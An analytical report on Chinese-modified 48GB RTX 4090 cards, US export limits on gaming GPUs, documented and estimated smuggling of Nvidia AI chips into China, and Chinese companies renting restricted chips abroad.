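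The blogger then timed large matrix multiplications, the main operation in a neural network, at 79 sizes. The best result was 170.3 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, 3% above Nvidia's official figure for a normal 4090. An H100 is rated at about 990 trillion for the same kind of work, almost six times as much.

The speed gap between the 4090 and the H100 is wider in training than the US speed score, TPP, suggests. The 4090's TPP is a third of the H100's, but TPP uses a card's highest advertised speed, which the 4090 reaches only when it adds up results at low precision. Training normally requires adding them up at higher precision, and Nvidia halves the speed of its gaming cards in that mode. TPP therefore makes the 4090 look about twice as useful for training as it is.

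When one person is chatting with a model, memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed. In main-horse's test, a model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits wrote 61 tokens per second, and one with 13 billion wrote 36. The card read memory at a little over 900 gigabytes per second in both cases. A compressed 70-billion-parameter model takes up 38.9 gigabytes, so at that speed the card would write 23 or 24 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. An H100 could write about three and a half times as many, and its advantage is much larger when it serves many users at once, because it can then use its extra arithmetic capacity.

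The modified card also outperformed the workstation card it resembles, the RTX 6000 Ada, which generated about 33 tokens per second with the 13-billion-parameter model. In an image-generation test, the RTX 6000 Ada completed 2.8 steps per second, compared with 3.36 for the modified card and 3.51 for a normal 4090. The blogger attributes the small gap between the modified and normal 4090s to a difference in software settings.

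This short test of one server can't show how long such cards last. Its author concludes only that there is "at least one 4090 48GB on planet earth" that performs as expected.

### Seven cards against an H100 server

The same server did much worse when its cards had to work together. Main-horse timed an all-reduce, which adds up the gradients from every card and gives each card the total. With 4 gigabytes of data, the seven cards managed 79 gigabits (9.9 gigabytes) per second, which required each card to send and receive about 17 gigabytes per second.

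The links in an H100 server can carry 450 gigabytes per second in each direction for every chip, 26 times as much. Even the A800, with its reduced links, could carry 200. The blogger at first called the all-reduce test pointless because the server lacked an unofficial driver change that lets ordinary 4090s send data directly to each other. According to a later correction, the change doesn't work on the modified cards. Their data has to go through the computer's main memory.

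How much this matters depends on the size of the model. If each card can hold a complete copy, the cards only need to exchange gradients once per update. A model with 2 billion parameters has 4 gigabytes of gradients, which the seven cards can exchange in under half a second. If the cards averaged 30% of their measured speed, they could train such a model on 40 billion tokens in about 16 days, which is realistic for a university group or a hobbyist.

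With a 70-billion-parameter model, the cards have to share the work inside every layer. One common method combines the partial results four times per layer. For a model with 80 layers and 8,192 values per token, this comes to

4 × 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 5.2 megabytes per token.

The cards have enough computing power for about 2,800 tokens per second, but at 9.9 gigabytes per second they could exchange data for only about 1,900, so data transfer would limit their speed. In a server with eight H100s, the links are rated fast enough for about 49,000 tokens per second, well above the roughly 19,000 that the chips can compute.

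This comparison leaves out memory, which puts the gaming cards at a further disadvantage. Training the 70-billion-parameter model would take at least 24 of them, more than a server usually holds, and connections between servers are usually even slower. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, matching the arithmetic throughput of 20,000 H100s would take about 120,000 RTX 4090s. These would draw around 54 megawatts, nearly four times as much as the H100s, and would use much of that power while waiting for data from other cards. Adding memory to each card lets a model be split into fewer pieces, but it doesn't speed up the connections between cards.

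### Nvidia's limits on its own gaming cards

Nvidia chose to give its gaming cards weak links to each other. The RTX 3090, from 2020, had a connector for a fast link to a second card, but Nvidia dropped it from the 4090. The 4090's halved training speed and 24 gigabytes of memory are also choices, since the RTX 6000 Ada uses the same GPU design and has neither limit. Nvidia has a commercial reason for these choices, because a company that could do its AI work on $1,599 gaming cards would have little reason to pay $7,000 for an RTX 6000 Ada.

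Nvidia's license for its gaming drivers is also a legal barrier. Since late 2017, it has prohibited using the drivers in data centers, except for blockchain processing. The Chinese cloud companies that rent out modified cards are probably violating these terms, but Nvidia would have to enforce them in a Chinese court against companies that may have bought the cards third-hand. The clause is unlikely to affect a hobbyist with two cards at home, who isn't running a data center.

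### Who buys them, and what else they could buy

Outside China, the buyers are mostly people who run open-weight models at home. They trade benchmarks and building advice on forums such as Reddit's LocalLLaMA. Some want to keep private documents off company servers or avoid usage fees, and many enjoy getting a large model to run on a small machine. By early 2025 they could find the 48-gigabyte cards in second-hand listings and watch Russian reviewers take them apart. Main-horse liked the test results enough to order some of the cards, but declined to say where to buy them, citing ownership of Nvidia shares.

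Modified cards have drawbacks. The blower fan on the one Hardware Corner describes reached 65 decibels, about as loud as a vacuum cleaner in the next room, though it kept the GPU at around 70°C and the memory at 86°C. A quieter water-cooled version also exists. The GPU showed signs of heavy use and had probably come from a used card. The original manufacturer won't honor the warranty on a converted card, and soldering quality varies between workshops.

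Hardware Corner's *96GB VRAM LLM PC Build Under $10K?* compared two modified cards with one RTX Pro 6000, a newer Nvidia workstation card with 96 gigabytes of memory. In March 2025 the pair cost about $6,800 and the workstation card $8,565. The workstation card had nearly twice the memory speed, along with error correction, official support and the convenience of a single card. The article recommended the modified pair for people on a budget who mainly want to run models. That seems too favorable to the pair given a saving of about a fifth, especially for anyone who depends on the machine for work.

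Several unmodified options cost less. In June 2026 a used RTX 3090 with 24 gigabytes sold for $700 to $1,000, according to Local AI Master (2026), a site for home users. The site rates the 3090 the best value for local AI, six years after its launch. Two of them hold a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits and can still use the fast link between cards that Nvidia removed from later gaming models. The AI Bench, another enthusiast site, puts the price of a pair at about $1,800.

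The prices below come from these sites and from the Tom's Hardware reports. They are from different dates, and the market has changed a great deal since some of them.

| Option | Memory | Price | Date | Price per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two used RTX 3090s | 48 GB | about $1,800 | June 2026 | $38 |
| Apple Mac Studio (M4 Max) | 64 GB | $3,199 | June 2026 | $50 |
| Modified RTX 4090D | 48 GB | $2,735–5,470 | April 2025 | $57–114 |
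| RTX Pro 6000 | 96 GB | $8,565 | March 2025 | $89 |
| Used RTX 4090 | 24 GB | about $2,374 | June 2026 | $99 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | about $8,500 | October 2026 | $266 |

A modified 4090 probably costs more today than in 2025, because workshops now pay more for the used cards they modify. The AI Bench estimates that the price of a used 4090 rose by about $1,400 in the first half of 2026.

Apple's computers share one pool of memory between the processor and the graphics unit, so the larger ones can hold AI models with more than 100 billion parameters at 4 bits each. They are quiet and have a warranty. But they calculate slowly, so a user who pastes in a long document waits a long time for the answer to begin. In August 2026, the technology blog Starmorph suggested a used RTX A6000, an older workstation card, for people who want a single Nvidia card with 48 gigabytes of memory. It rated AMD's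 cards as good value for their memory with the right software, and Intel's as more experimental. Most AI software is written first for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so owners of other cards often have to wait for support or do some of the work of adapting the software themselves.

### The RTX 5090 and the shortage of 2026

The workshops have since moved on to the RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of much faster memory. Nvidia's published speeds give it a TPP of about 6,700, well above the 4,800 limit for gaming cards. *Potajemne nagranie pokazuje, dlaczego zniknęły karty GeForce RTX 5090. Chciwa prowizorka* (Spider's Web, 2026) describes footage from October 2026 that shows dozens of 5090s on workbenches, including expensive special editions, as workers move the GPUs and memory chips to two-slot server cards. The rebuilt cards still have 32 gigabytes.

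Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026) points out that an estimate that the factories convert thousands of cards a day also rests on leaked footage. Even 2,000 a day would come to 730,000 a year, and footage of a few busy workshops can't support a number that large.

Other companies skip the conversion. Photographs from September 2026 show pallets of boxed retail RTX 5090s at a site where workers were assembling AI servers, according to 3DM's *AI企业被曝批量采购RTX 5090组建服务器 部分零售报价突破5000美元* (2026). The card launched at $1,999, but by September some shops were asking more than $5,000, and in October it cost $8,500 on Amazon.

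The workshops are not the only possible explanation for this. *NVIDIA May Scrap RTX 5090 Production To Feed Surging AI Demand* (Lilly, 2026) relayed rumors that Nvidia was saving the 5090's GPU for workstation cards. An Nvidia executive reportedly replied that the company was still shipping the 5090 in limited quantities (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages*). Traders in Shenzhen blamed data centers for using up components that gaming cards also need. Even the RTX 5060, a modest card of little interest to AI companies, doubled in price there in two months, which fits the traders' explanation better than the one about workshops.

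High prices also attract fraud. In September 2026 a Shenzhen company advertised a 5090 with 96 gigabytes for $3,888, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba*. The memory is plausible, because the RTX Pro 6000 has the same GPU design and the same amount of memory, but the price is implausible at 35% below that of an unmodified 5090 in the United States. Gerke, in *RTX 5090 mit 96 GB in China aufgetaucht*, also questioned the price and the specifications. *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die* (Nasir, 2026) describes a card sold a few months earlier that turned out to have a plastic GPU and no working memory.

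### Are controls on gaming cards worth their cost?

Only two of Nvidia's gaming cards, the 4090 and the 5090, exceed the US limit. Supporters of the limit can point out that Chinese factories quickly turned the 4090 into a server card and sold it to the kind of customers that export controls target, including public enterprises and labs that had run short of better chips. Most AI compute now goes to running models, which these cards do well, so exempting all gaming hardware would let Chinese companies buy a lot of useful capacity without a license. The limit also has little effect on ordinary buyers, because Chinese gamers can buy the 4090D, which Tom's Hardware expected to be about 5% slower than the 4090 in games.

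But the 4090D is also almost as good as the 4090 for AI. Nine of them have the same total TPP as eight 4090s, and the workshops can double their memory in the same way. The Financial Times suggested in early 2024 that the 4090D might be too weak for training language models, but Chinese cloud companies later rented it out with 48 gigabytes for AI work. Chinese AI companies also bought a million export-compliant Nvidia GPUs in a single year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*. Keeping out a somewhat faster gaming card makes little difference when companies buy compliant GPUs on that scale.

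Prices suggest that the limit doesn't keep the cards out. In November 2023 a 4090 cost over $2,700 in China, while the cheapest one in the United States cost $1,670, so the new rule seems to have had some effect at first. But in late October 2026 merchants in Shenzhen's electronics market openly quoted a little over 50,000 yuan (about $7,500) for an RTX 5090, according to Yicai Global's *Prices of High-End Consumer Discrete Graphics Cards at Shenzhen Huaqiangbei Market Rise*. The card cost more than that on Amazon that month. If smugglers faced serious obstacles, it should have cost much more in Shenzhen. Stores around the world sell gaming cards to anyone, and a card fits in a suitcase.

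Stricter controls on data-center chips also push buyers toward gaming cards. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that black-market prices in China for servers with five-year-old A100s tripled to as much as $82,000 in June 2026, after a crackdown on smuggling and a customs freeze, and that buyers turned to gaming GPUs. This could be a reason to close the gap for gaming cards, or a sign that the main controls are working, since buyers had to settle for hardware much worse for training.

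The second reading is more convincing if the purpose is to slow the training of frontier models, because gaming cards are bad for such training with or without a limit. If the purpose is to restrict how many models China can run, the present limit uses the wrong measure, because TPP doesn't include memory. A limit on memory size and speed would fit better, but to have much effect it would need to cover cards like the RTX 3090, which people have been buying for their home computers since 2020. BIS would then be regulating a mass-market product to stop companies that can already buy other chips legally. The current limit does little harm or good, and a stricter one would be far more disruptive without doing much to prevent large training runs.

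## How do restricted chips reach China, and how many have?

Most restricted AI chips that reach China without a license seem to travel inside complete servers that a company elsewhere in Asia ordered, supposedly for its own use. Individuals also send a few cards at a time, but these account for very little of the total. The most detailed recent estimate is that smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI compute. The estimate comes from a simulation, and the real number could be less than half or more than twice that.

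The evidence varies widely in strength. A few defendants have pleaded guilty. Prosecutors allege much larger schemes that no jury has yet considered, and journalists describe others based on accounts from brokers who use false names. Two disputed cases make up most of the documented total, so it matters whether each case rests on a charge, a plea or a press report.

### The small end of the trade

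Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) follows the trade through its small-scale participants. Reporters from the American outlet, which normally reviews PC hardware, spent about three weeks in Hong Kong, Taiwan and mainland China and filmed more than 12 hours of interviews. Each person they interviewed led them to at least one other, until they could connect a smuggler to a user.

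In the United States, the reporters spoke with a Chinese national who buys graphics cards, strips them and ships the GPUs to Chinese companies, in breach of US export law. One of the outlet's viewers met a smuggler, nicknamed "The Plug", who drove around several western states with a GPU testing rig in a Prius. In Hong Kong and on the mainland, the reporters found middlemen who match buyers with suppliers. They also visited independent repair shops that salvage GPUs from dead boards and sometimes rebuild a card with more memory than it originally had. Some of the chips these shops work on are under export control, though the shops don't set out to join a black market.

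Nvidia sold A100s and H800s to China legally before BIS restricted them, so finding a restricted chip there doesn't prove that it was smuggled. The reporters came across a pile of GPUs now under export control and met a professor who stressed that they were "legally obtained", which is quite possible.

Sellers in China have little reason to hide, because Chinese law doesn't prohibit the sale of chips that the United States has restricted (Epoch AI, *Diversion and resale*, 2026). WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* (November 2026) found companies that advertise such chips on their websites and in product catalogs. Several claim to resell them to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong.

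C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found evidence of small quantities of restricted chips in government records and trade data. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of much larger contracts. The group also traced 50 shipments that passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, or about $268,000 each, roughly the price of one server with eight H100s. C4ADS counted only chips named explicitly in the documents, so it considers its totals far too low.

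Demand is strong enough to support a much bigger business. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), says that only two of 22 notable AI models developed entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. Epoch AI says that smuggled hardware can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Gamers Nexus puts the market at billions of dollars a year, and a trade of that size needs far larger suppliers than individual sellers.

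### Operation Gatekeeper and other prosecutions

Operation Gatekeeper is one of the better-established large cases because a main defendant, the Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, as did his company, Hao Global. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They falsified shipping papers and received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China.

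The $160 million includes attempted exports, so it overstates the value of the chips that reached China. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s for Hao Global, the number that probably arrived according to the plea deal. At 2025 prices, these would cost $39 million to $53 million, at most a third of the $160 million.

Prosecutors charged two more men in the same investigation. Benlin Yuan ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, and Fanyue Gong owned a technology company in New York. Gong's workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Yuan allegedly helped make up a story to tell the authorities after they detained a shipment. The charges against both men had not been tested in court when the department announced the case in December 2025. By then, agents had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash. The department didn't say in the announcement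 what first drew investigators' attention.

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* counts 14 defendants in five American prosecutions, which have so far produced guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence. In a Tampa case, the supposed buyer was Janford Realtor, a property company that had never completed a real-estate deal. Epoch AI puts that case at 400 A100s, equivalent to 126 H100s. A Los Angeles case involves around 1,600 H100s. The paperwork listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination, and exports to neither country required a license at the time, so the shipments looked legal when they left.

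Authorities arrested two Americans and a Hong Kong citizen in March 2026 over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million. The three allegedly signed false statements that the servers weren't destined for China, according to *AI Chip Smuggling*, an analysis by the British research institute BISI. If each server held eight GPUs, the usual number, the order was for 6,000 chips.

Asian governments have also brought cases. Singapore charged three people with fraud in February 2025, in a case involving $390 million of servers. In Taiwan, whose companies assemble many of the world's AI servers, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people in August 2026. They allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300, a successor to the B200, entered China. At eight GPUs per server, that is about 600 chips. Counting each B300 as one B200, they equal around 1,500 H100s, slightly fewer than Hao Global's.

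### The Super Micro servers

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people in a case many times larger than these, involving servers made by Super Micro, a California company. Wally Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Steven Chang managed its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun worked as an outside broker.

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment doesn't name, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claimed to be their user, and then sent most of them to China in unmarked boxes. Prosecutors give a firm figure for only one period, from late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth of servers went to China.

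Epoch AI estimates that the full $2.5 billion corresponds to about 80,000 chips, equivalent in computing power to 141,000 H100s because half were B200s. By the same ratio, $510 million would be about 16,000 chips. If the allegation is right, the scheme moved nine times as many chips in about three weeks as Hao Global got to China in eight months.

The buyer's purchases aroused suspicion long before the indictment. BIS put Super Micro's shipments to the buyer on hold, and in August 2025 Super Micro's compliance staff carried out an audit that recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's sites. Prosecutors say that these were non-working replicas that fooled the auditors, and that the real servers had already left for China. In December 2025, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker preparing some of the same replicas for display before a Commerce Department inspection. Both the auditors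 and the Commerce Department inspectors visited because the paperwork alone hadn't settled the matter.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The plea covers four counts, including a conspiracy to obstruct justice that wasn't among the original charges (China Economic Review, 2026, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*). Sun also agreed to testify if prosecutors ask.

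Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, four months before Sun's sentencing. Chang remains at large. Prosecutors haven't charged Super Micro itself, and its independent directors hired a law firm to investigate (Fortune, 2026). Sun's plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed, but it doesn't show that all $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China.

### Nvidia's changing account

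In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". According to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026), Huang reasoned that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes, so nobody could slip it into a backpack, and that customers monitored themselves carefully.

This was already hard to defend, because Singapore had brought its fraud case in February and newspapers had been interviewing smugglers since the summer of 2024. The busiest weeks of the alleged Super Micro scheme also fell that spring, although the public didn't know it yet. Although a system is too heavy to smuggle in a backpack, a company can still order systems by the pallet and lie about the destination.

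Huang gave a different answer to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026: "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He described "sources of leakages" in the supply chain but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). In his prepared statement, as summarized in CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), he said Nvidia hadn't knowingly sold to any company that diverted chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of repeatedly lying to the public and investors to justify sales to China.

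The admission confirms that smuggling happens but doesn't show how much Nvidia knew. How much it knew matters legally, even if the company never saw proof.

Many of the senators' questions concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and Huang's undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 GPUs. Bloomberg reported that when Nvidia cataloged the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The difference of 50,000 chips is the second-largest entry in Epoch AI's list of suspected diversions, but some of the missing chips could have been in storage or on their way to another site. Epoch AI's estimate of how many reached China therefore ranges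 from zero to 50,000.

Another much-discussed gap is weaker evidence that restricted chips reached China. In fiscal 2025, customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue, but less than 2% of its shipments went there. Nvidia said customers used Singapore to centralize their invoices, which multinational companies often do. The figures therefore show only that Nvidia's published sales by country couldn't be used to tell where its chips were.

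### Estimating the total

Smugglers don't declare their chips, so researchers estimate the number with models based on known cases. In the June 2025 CNAS report, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer many times picks a random value for each unknown from a plausible range and calculates the total. The 140,000 figure is the median of those totals.

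The model assumes that chips reach China in two main ways. Shell companies buy fairly small numbers from resellers in third countries and send them on, and smugglers set up real cloud companies that buy large numbers from server makers and pass on a portion. The inputs include the number of these companies and the size of their orders. News reports cover only a few examples of each type of company, so the estimates range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips.

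Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. That is close to the model's result, but they call the listings patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers have an incentive to exaggerate, and different sellers may be advertising the same chips.

Epoch AI's estimate of April 2026 uses two methods. One starts from known diversions outside China and adjusts for those that nobody has noticed. The documented cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. A rough hand calculation shows how the adjustment works. Taking the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for Super Micro and Megaspeed reduces the documented total to about 190,000. Epoch AI assumes that reports are about 80% accurate, which leaves around 150,000. It also assumes that investigators and journalists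 have detected about a quarter of all diversion:

150,000 ÷ 0.25 = 600,000.

The estimate would be about 190,000 with a detection rate of 80% and 1.5 million with a rate of 10%. The full simulation has a median of 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate explains nearly all of the spread. Epoch AI chose 25% partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, where studies suggest that authorities catch a quarter to a third of offenses. It expects a higher rate than for drugs because catching a chip smuggler often exposes earlier shipments. Its 25% figure is a sensible guess, but nobody has measured the rate for chips.

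The other method estimates sales inside China by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. In the summer of 2024, The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Total sales that year could therefore range from fewer than 8,000 chips to 1.8 million, though the simulation gives these extremes little weight. After adding an allowance for companies that bypass the dealers, Epoch AI's median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

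Epoch AI then averages random draws from the two methods, giving more weight to the one that starts from known diversions. This gives a median of 660,000 and a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The bottom of this range is higher than that of either method alone, which is justified only if the methods tend to err independently. But both rely heavily on press investigations and some of the same cases, so the lower limit of 290,000 is less reliable than it appears.

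The table compares Epoch AI's results with those of CNAS and with a ChinaTalk analyst's estimate for 2025. The 90% ranges are in brackets.

| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
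| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The estimates agree fairly well on the number of chips. They differ more on computing power because Epoch AI assumes that newer chips, such as the B200, made up about half of the 2025 total. Their agreement only modestly supports the numbers, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method.

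Epoch AI's figures imply that China obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production through 2025. Smuggled chips would then make up about 19% of China's total compute at the bottom of the estimated range, 35% at the median and 57% at the top. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 restriction, and at the median estimate the smuggled chips have three times the arithmetic capacity of those H20s.

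A total of 660,000 H100s would be enough for 33 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP, at 20,000 chips each, but only if the chips were in 33 large clusters. The dealers whom reporters interviewed mostly described orders of a few hundred to a few thousand chips, so many of the chips are probably scattered among smaller data centers, where they are more useful for running models than for training them.

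### A gap in the trade figures

Customs data offer a way to check for smuggling without relying on court cases or dealers' stories. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (September 2026) compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China reported $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion in server exports to China.

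Smuggling would explain the $3.2 billion gap. An exporter evading controls has a reason to misstate the goods or their destination, while the Chinese importer can usually declare them accurately. A seizure in October 2026 fits this pattern. Malaysian officials intercepted AI servers falsely declared as electrical components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The shipment was worth $12.2 million, or about 0.4% of the gap.

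Two countries' trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons. Importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where the goods are going next, so a server that passes through Hong Kong can appear under different partners. Customs officers may classify the same machine differently. The server category also includes ordinary machines without restricted chips. Juniewicz calls the data consistent with smuggling, but the data can't prove that smuggling occurred.

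If the whole gap were AI servers at the prices in the Super Micro case, it would amount to about 100,000 chips, equivalent to 180,000 H100s. If the Chinese import values included a black-market markup of 50 to 100%, the total would fall to the equivalent of 90,000 to 120,000 H100s. These are large numbers for one country over two years, and they make the low end of the smuggling estimates less likely. But many of these chips are probably also in the Super Micro and Megaspeed totals, so adding the figures together would count them twice.

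### DeepSeek and the Blackwell fingerprint

US officials and news reports had accused DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, of using banned Blackwell chips, but had not published technical evidence. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* presented technical evidence. It found numerical patterns that match Blackwell hardware in six open-weight models released since April by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. Earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper, the generation that includes the H100.

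The method uses the random numbers that a developer fills a new model with before training. These numbers depend partly on the hardware that generates them, and traces of them remain in the finished model after training adjusts them. The researchers recovered those traces and searched for the chip and settings that would reproduce them. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, they confirmed the match on actual Blackwell chips.

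This is good evidence that the companies had access to Blackwells, but weaker evidence that they trained on them, because a developer could generate the starting values on one machine and train on others. Unemployment Labs acknowledges this possibility. Training on Blackwells is still the more natural explanation, especially since the same change appears at four companies within months.

The fingerprint doesn't show where the chips were. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) points out that Chinese companies may have used overseas data centers, which was largely legal at the time. The smuggling estimates exclude rented chips, so they shouldn't count a Blackwell rented in Malaysia to train a Chinese model. The earlier Hopper matches are even weaker evidence of smuggling, because Nvidia had legally sold two Hopper chips, the H800 and H20, to China.

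### Do small smugglers matter?

Epoch AI's list of cases ranges from six chips to 80,000. The table groups them by size, with the H100-equivalents rounded.

| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| College student | 6 | 2 | Press report |
| Shenzhen merchant | 60 | 19 | Press report |
| Tampa (Janford Realtor) | 400 | 126 | US prosecution |
| Los Angeles | 1,600 | 1,600 | US prosecution |
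| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Guilty plea |
| Three brokers | 9,200 | 9,200 | Press reports |
| Singapore fraud case | 15,600 | 15,600 | Charges |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | Gap in inventory |
| Super Micro | 80,000 | 141,000 | One guilty plea, two defendants with pending charges |

Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about 90% of the computing power on the list. The student and the merchant together account for 21 H100-equivalents. Small smugglers are harder to detect, so the list surely misses many of them. But even a thousand times as much small-scale smuggling would total 21,000 H100-equivalents, about 3% of Epoch AI's median estimate.

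An estimate for the Plug's sort of business gives a similar answer. If one person shipped ten RTX 4090s to China every week, a year's shipments would equal about 174 H100s by the US speed score. At that rate, it would take about 165 years to match what the alleged Super Micro scheme moved in three weeks.

Small dealers inside China play a larger role. If 70 of them each sold 30 chips a month, they would sell about 25,000 a year, or 15% of Epoch AI's estimate for 2024. However, many are probably reselling chips that a large company diverted, since Super Micro's products were popular on the black market. Stopping one large diversion could therefore leave dozens of dealers with little to sell. If a single dealer were shut down, its customers would just buy from another.

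Repair shops may also contribute more to China's supply than people who carry cards across borders. Owners of smuggled chips can't easily send them back to Nvidia under warranty, and each chip a shop repairs is one that doesn't have to be replaced by smuggling. If 5% of the roughly 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate failed each year, about 23,000 would need repair, more than the number of chips in any case on the list except Megaspeed and Super Micro. There are no public data on how many of these chips the shops fix.

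Small quantities matter most if the aim is to keep the chips from the Chinese military. Most of the universities and institutes in the C4ADS study have ties to the government and the defense industry. Their 56 chips are too few to matter in a race to train the largest models, but if they were H100s, they could run six copies of a model the size of DeepSeek v3, which might be enough for a military research group.

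## Can restricted chips be rented instead of imported?

Chinese companies have rented restricted chips abroad, and until November 2026 they could mostly do so legally. Recent estimates put the rented compute at roughly 670,000 to a million H100-equivalents, at least as much as smugglers are thought to have brought into China. The largest of these arrangements now need a US license, but small rentals and rentals from data centers in the United States do not.

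### Why renting was a gap

Export law deals mainly with goods that cross a border. Someone in Shanghai who rents a GPU in Singapore sends it a program and data, and gets back results such as a trained model. The chip stays in Singapore, so BIS long held that nobody had exported anything. It took a similar view of software, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains. A company could let foreigners use a program on an American server as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

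BIS could restrict rentals from foreign data centers by attaching conditions on remote use to its chip export licenses. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) notes that BIS had historically not used this power. BIS has much less power over data centers in the United States, where the Commerce Department has let Chinese companies use Nvidia chips under both Biden and Trump, according to *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026).

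### Hobbyists, corporate tenants and subsidiaries

On online marketplaces such as Vast.ai and RunPod, anyone with a payment card can rent a GPU by the hour. Some of the machines are in data centers, and others belong to individuals with a spare gaming card. Renting is often the cheapest way for a hobbyist to use a data-center chip. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to retrain every parameter of a 32-billion-parameter model. The same job would take at least eleven modified RTX 4090s. Even at $5 an hour per chip, renting the server for a weekend would cost about $1,900, while the chips alone would cost at least $176,000 to buy.

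Large Chinese companies instead reserve whole clusters from a foreign cloud company, often for five to seven years. Tan describes two such deals. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, and Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 B200s. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned an even larger cluster in Malaysia with Aolani Cloud, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

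The table compares these deals with the November rule's limit of about 760 H100s, counting each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100s.

| Renter | Chips | H100-equivalents | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist with one server | 8 H100s | 8 | about 1% |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwells | 5,750 | 8 times |
| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 B200s | 37,500 | 50 times |
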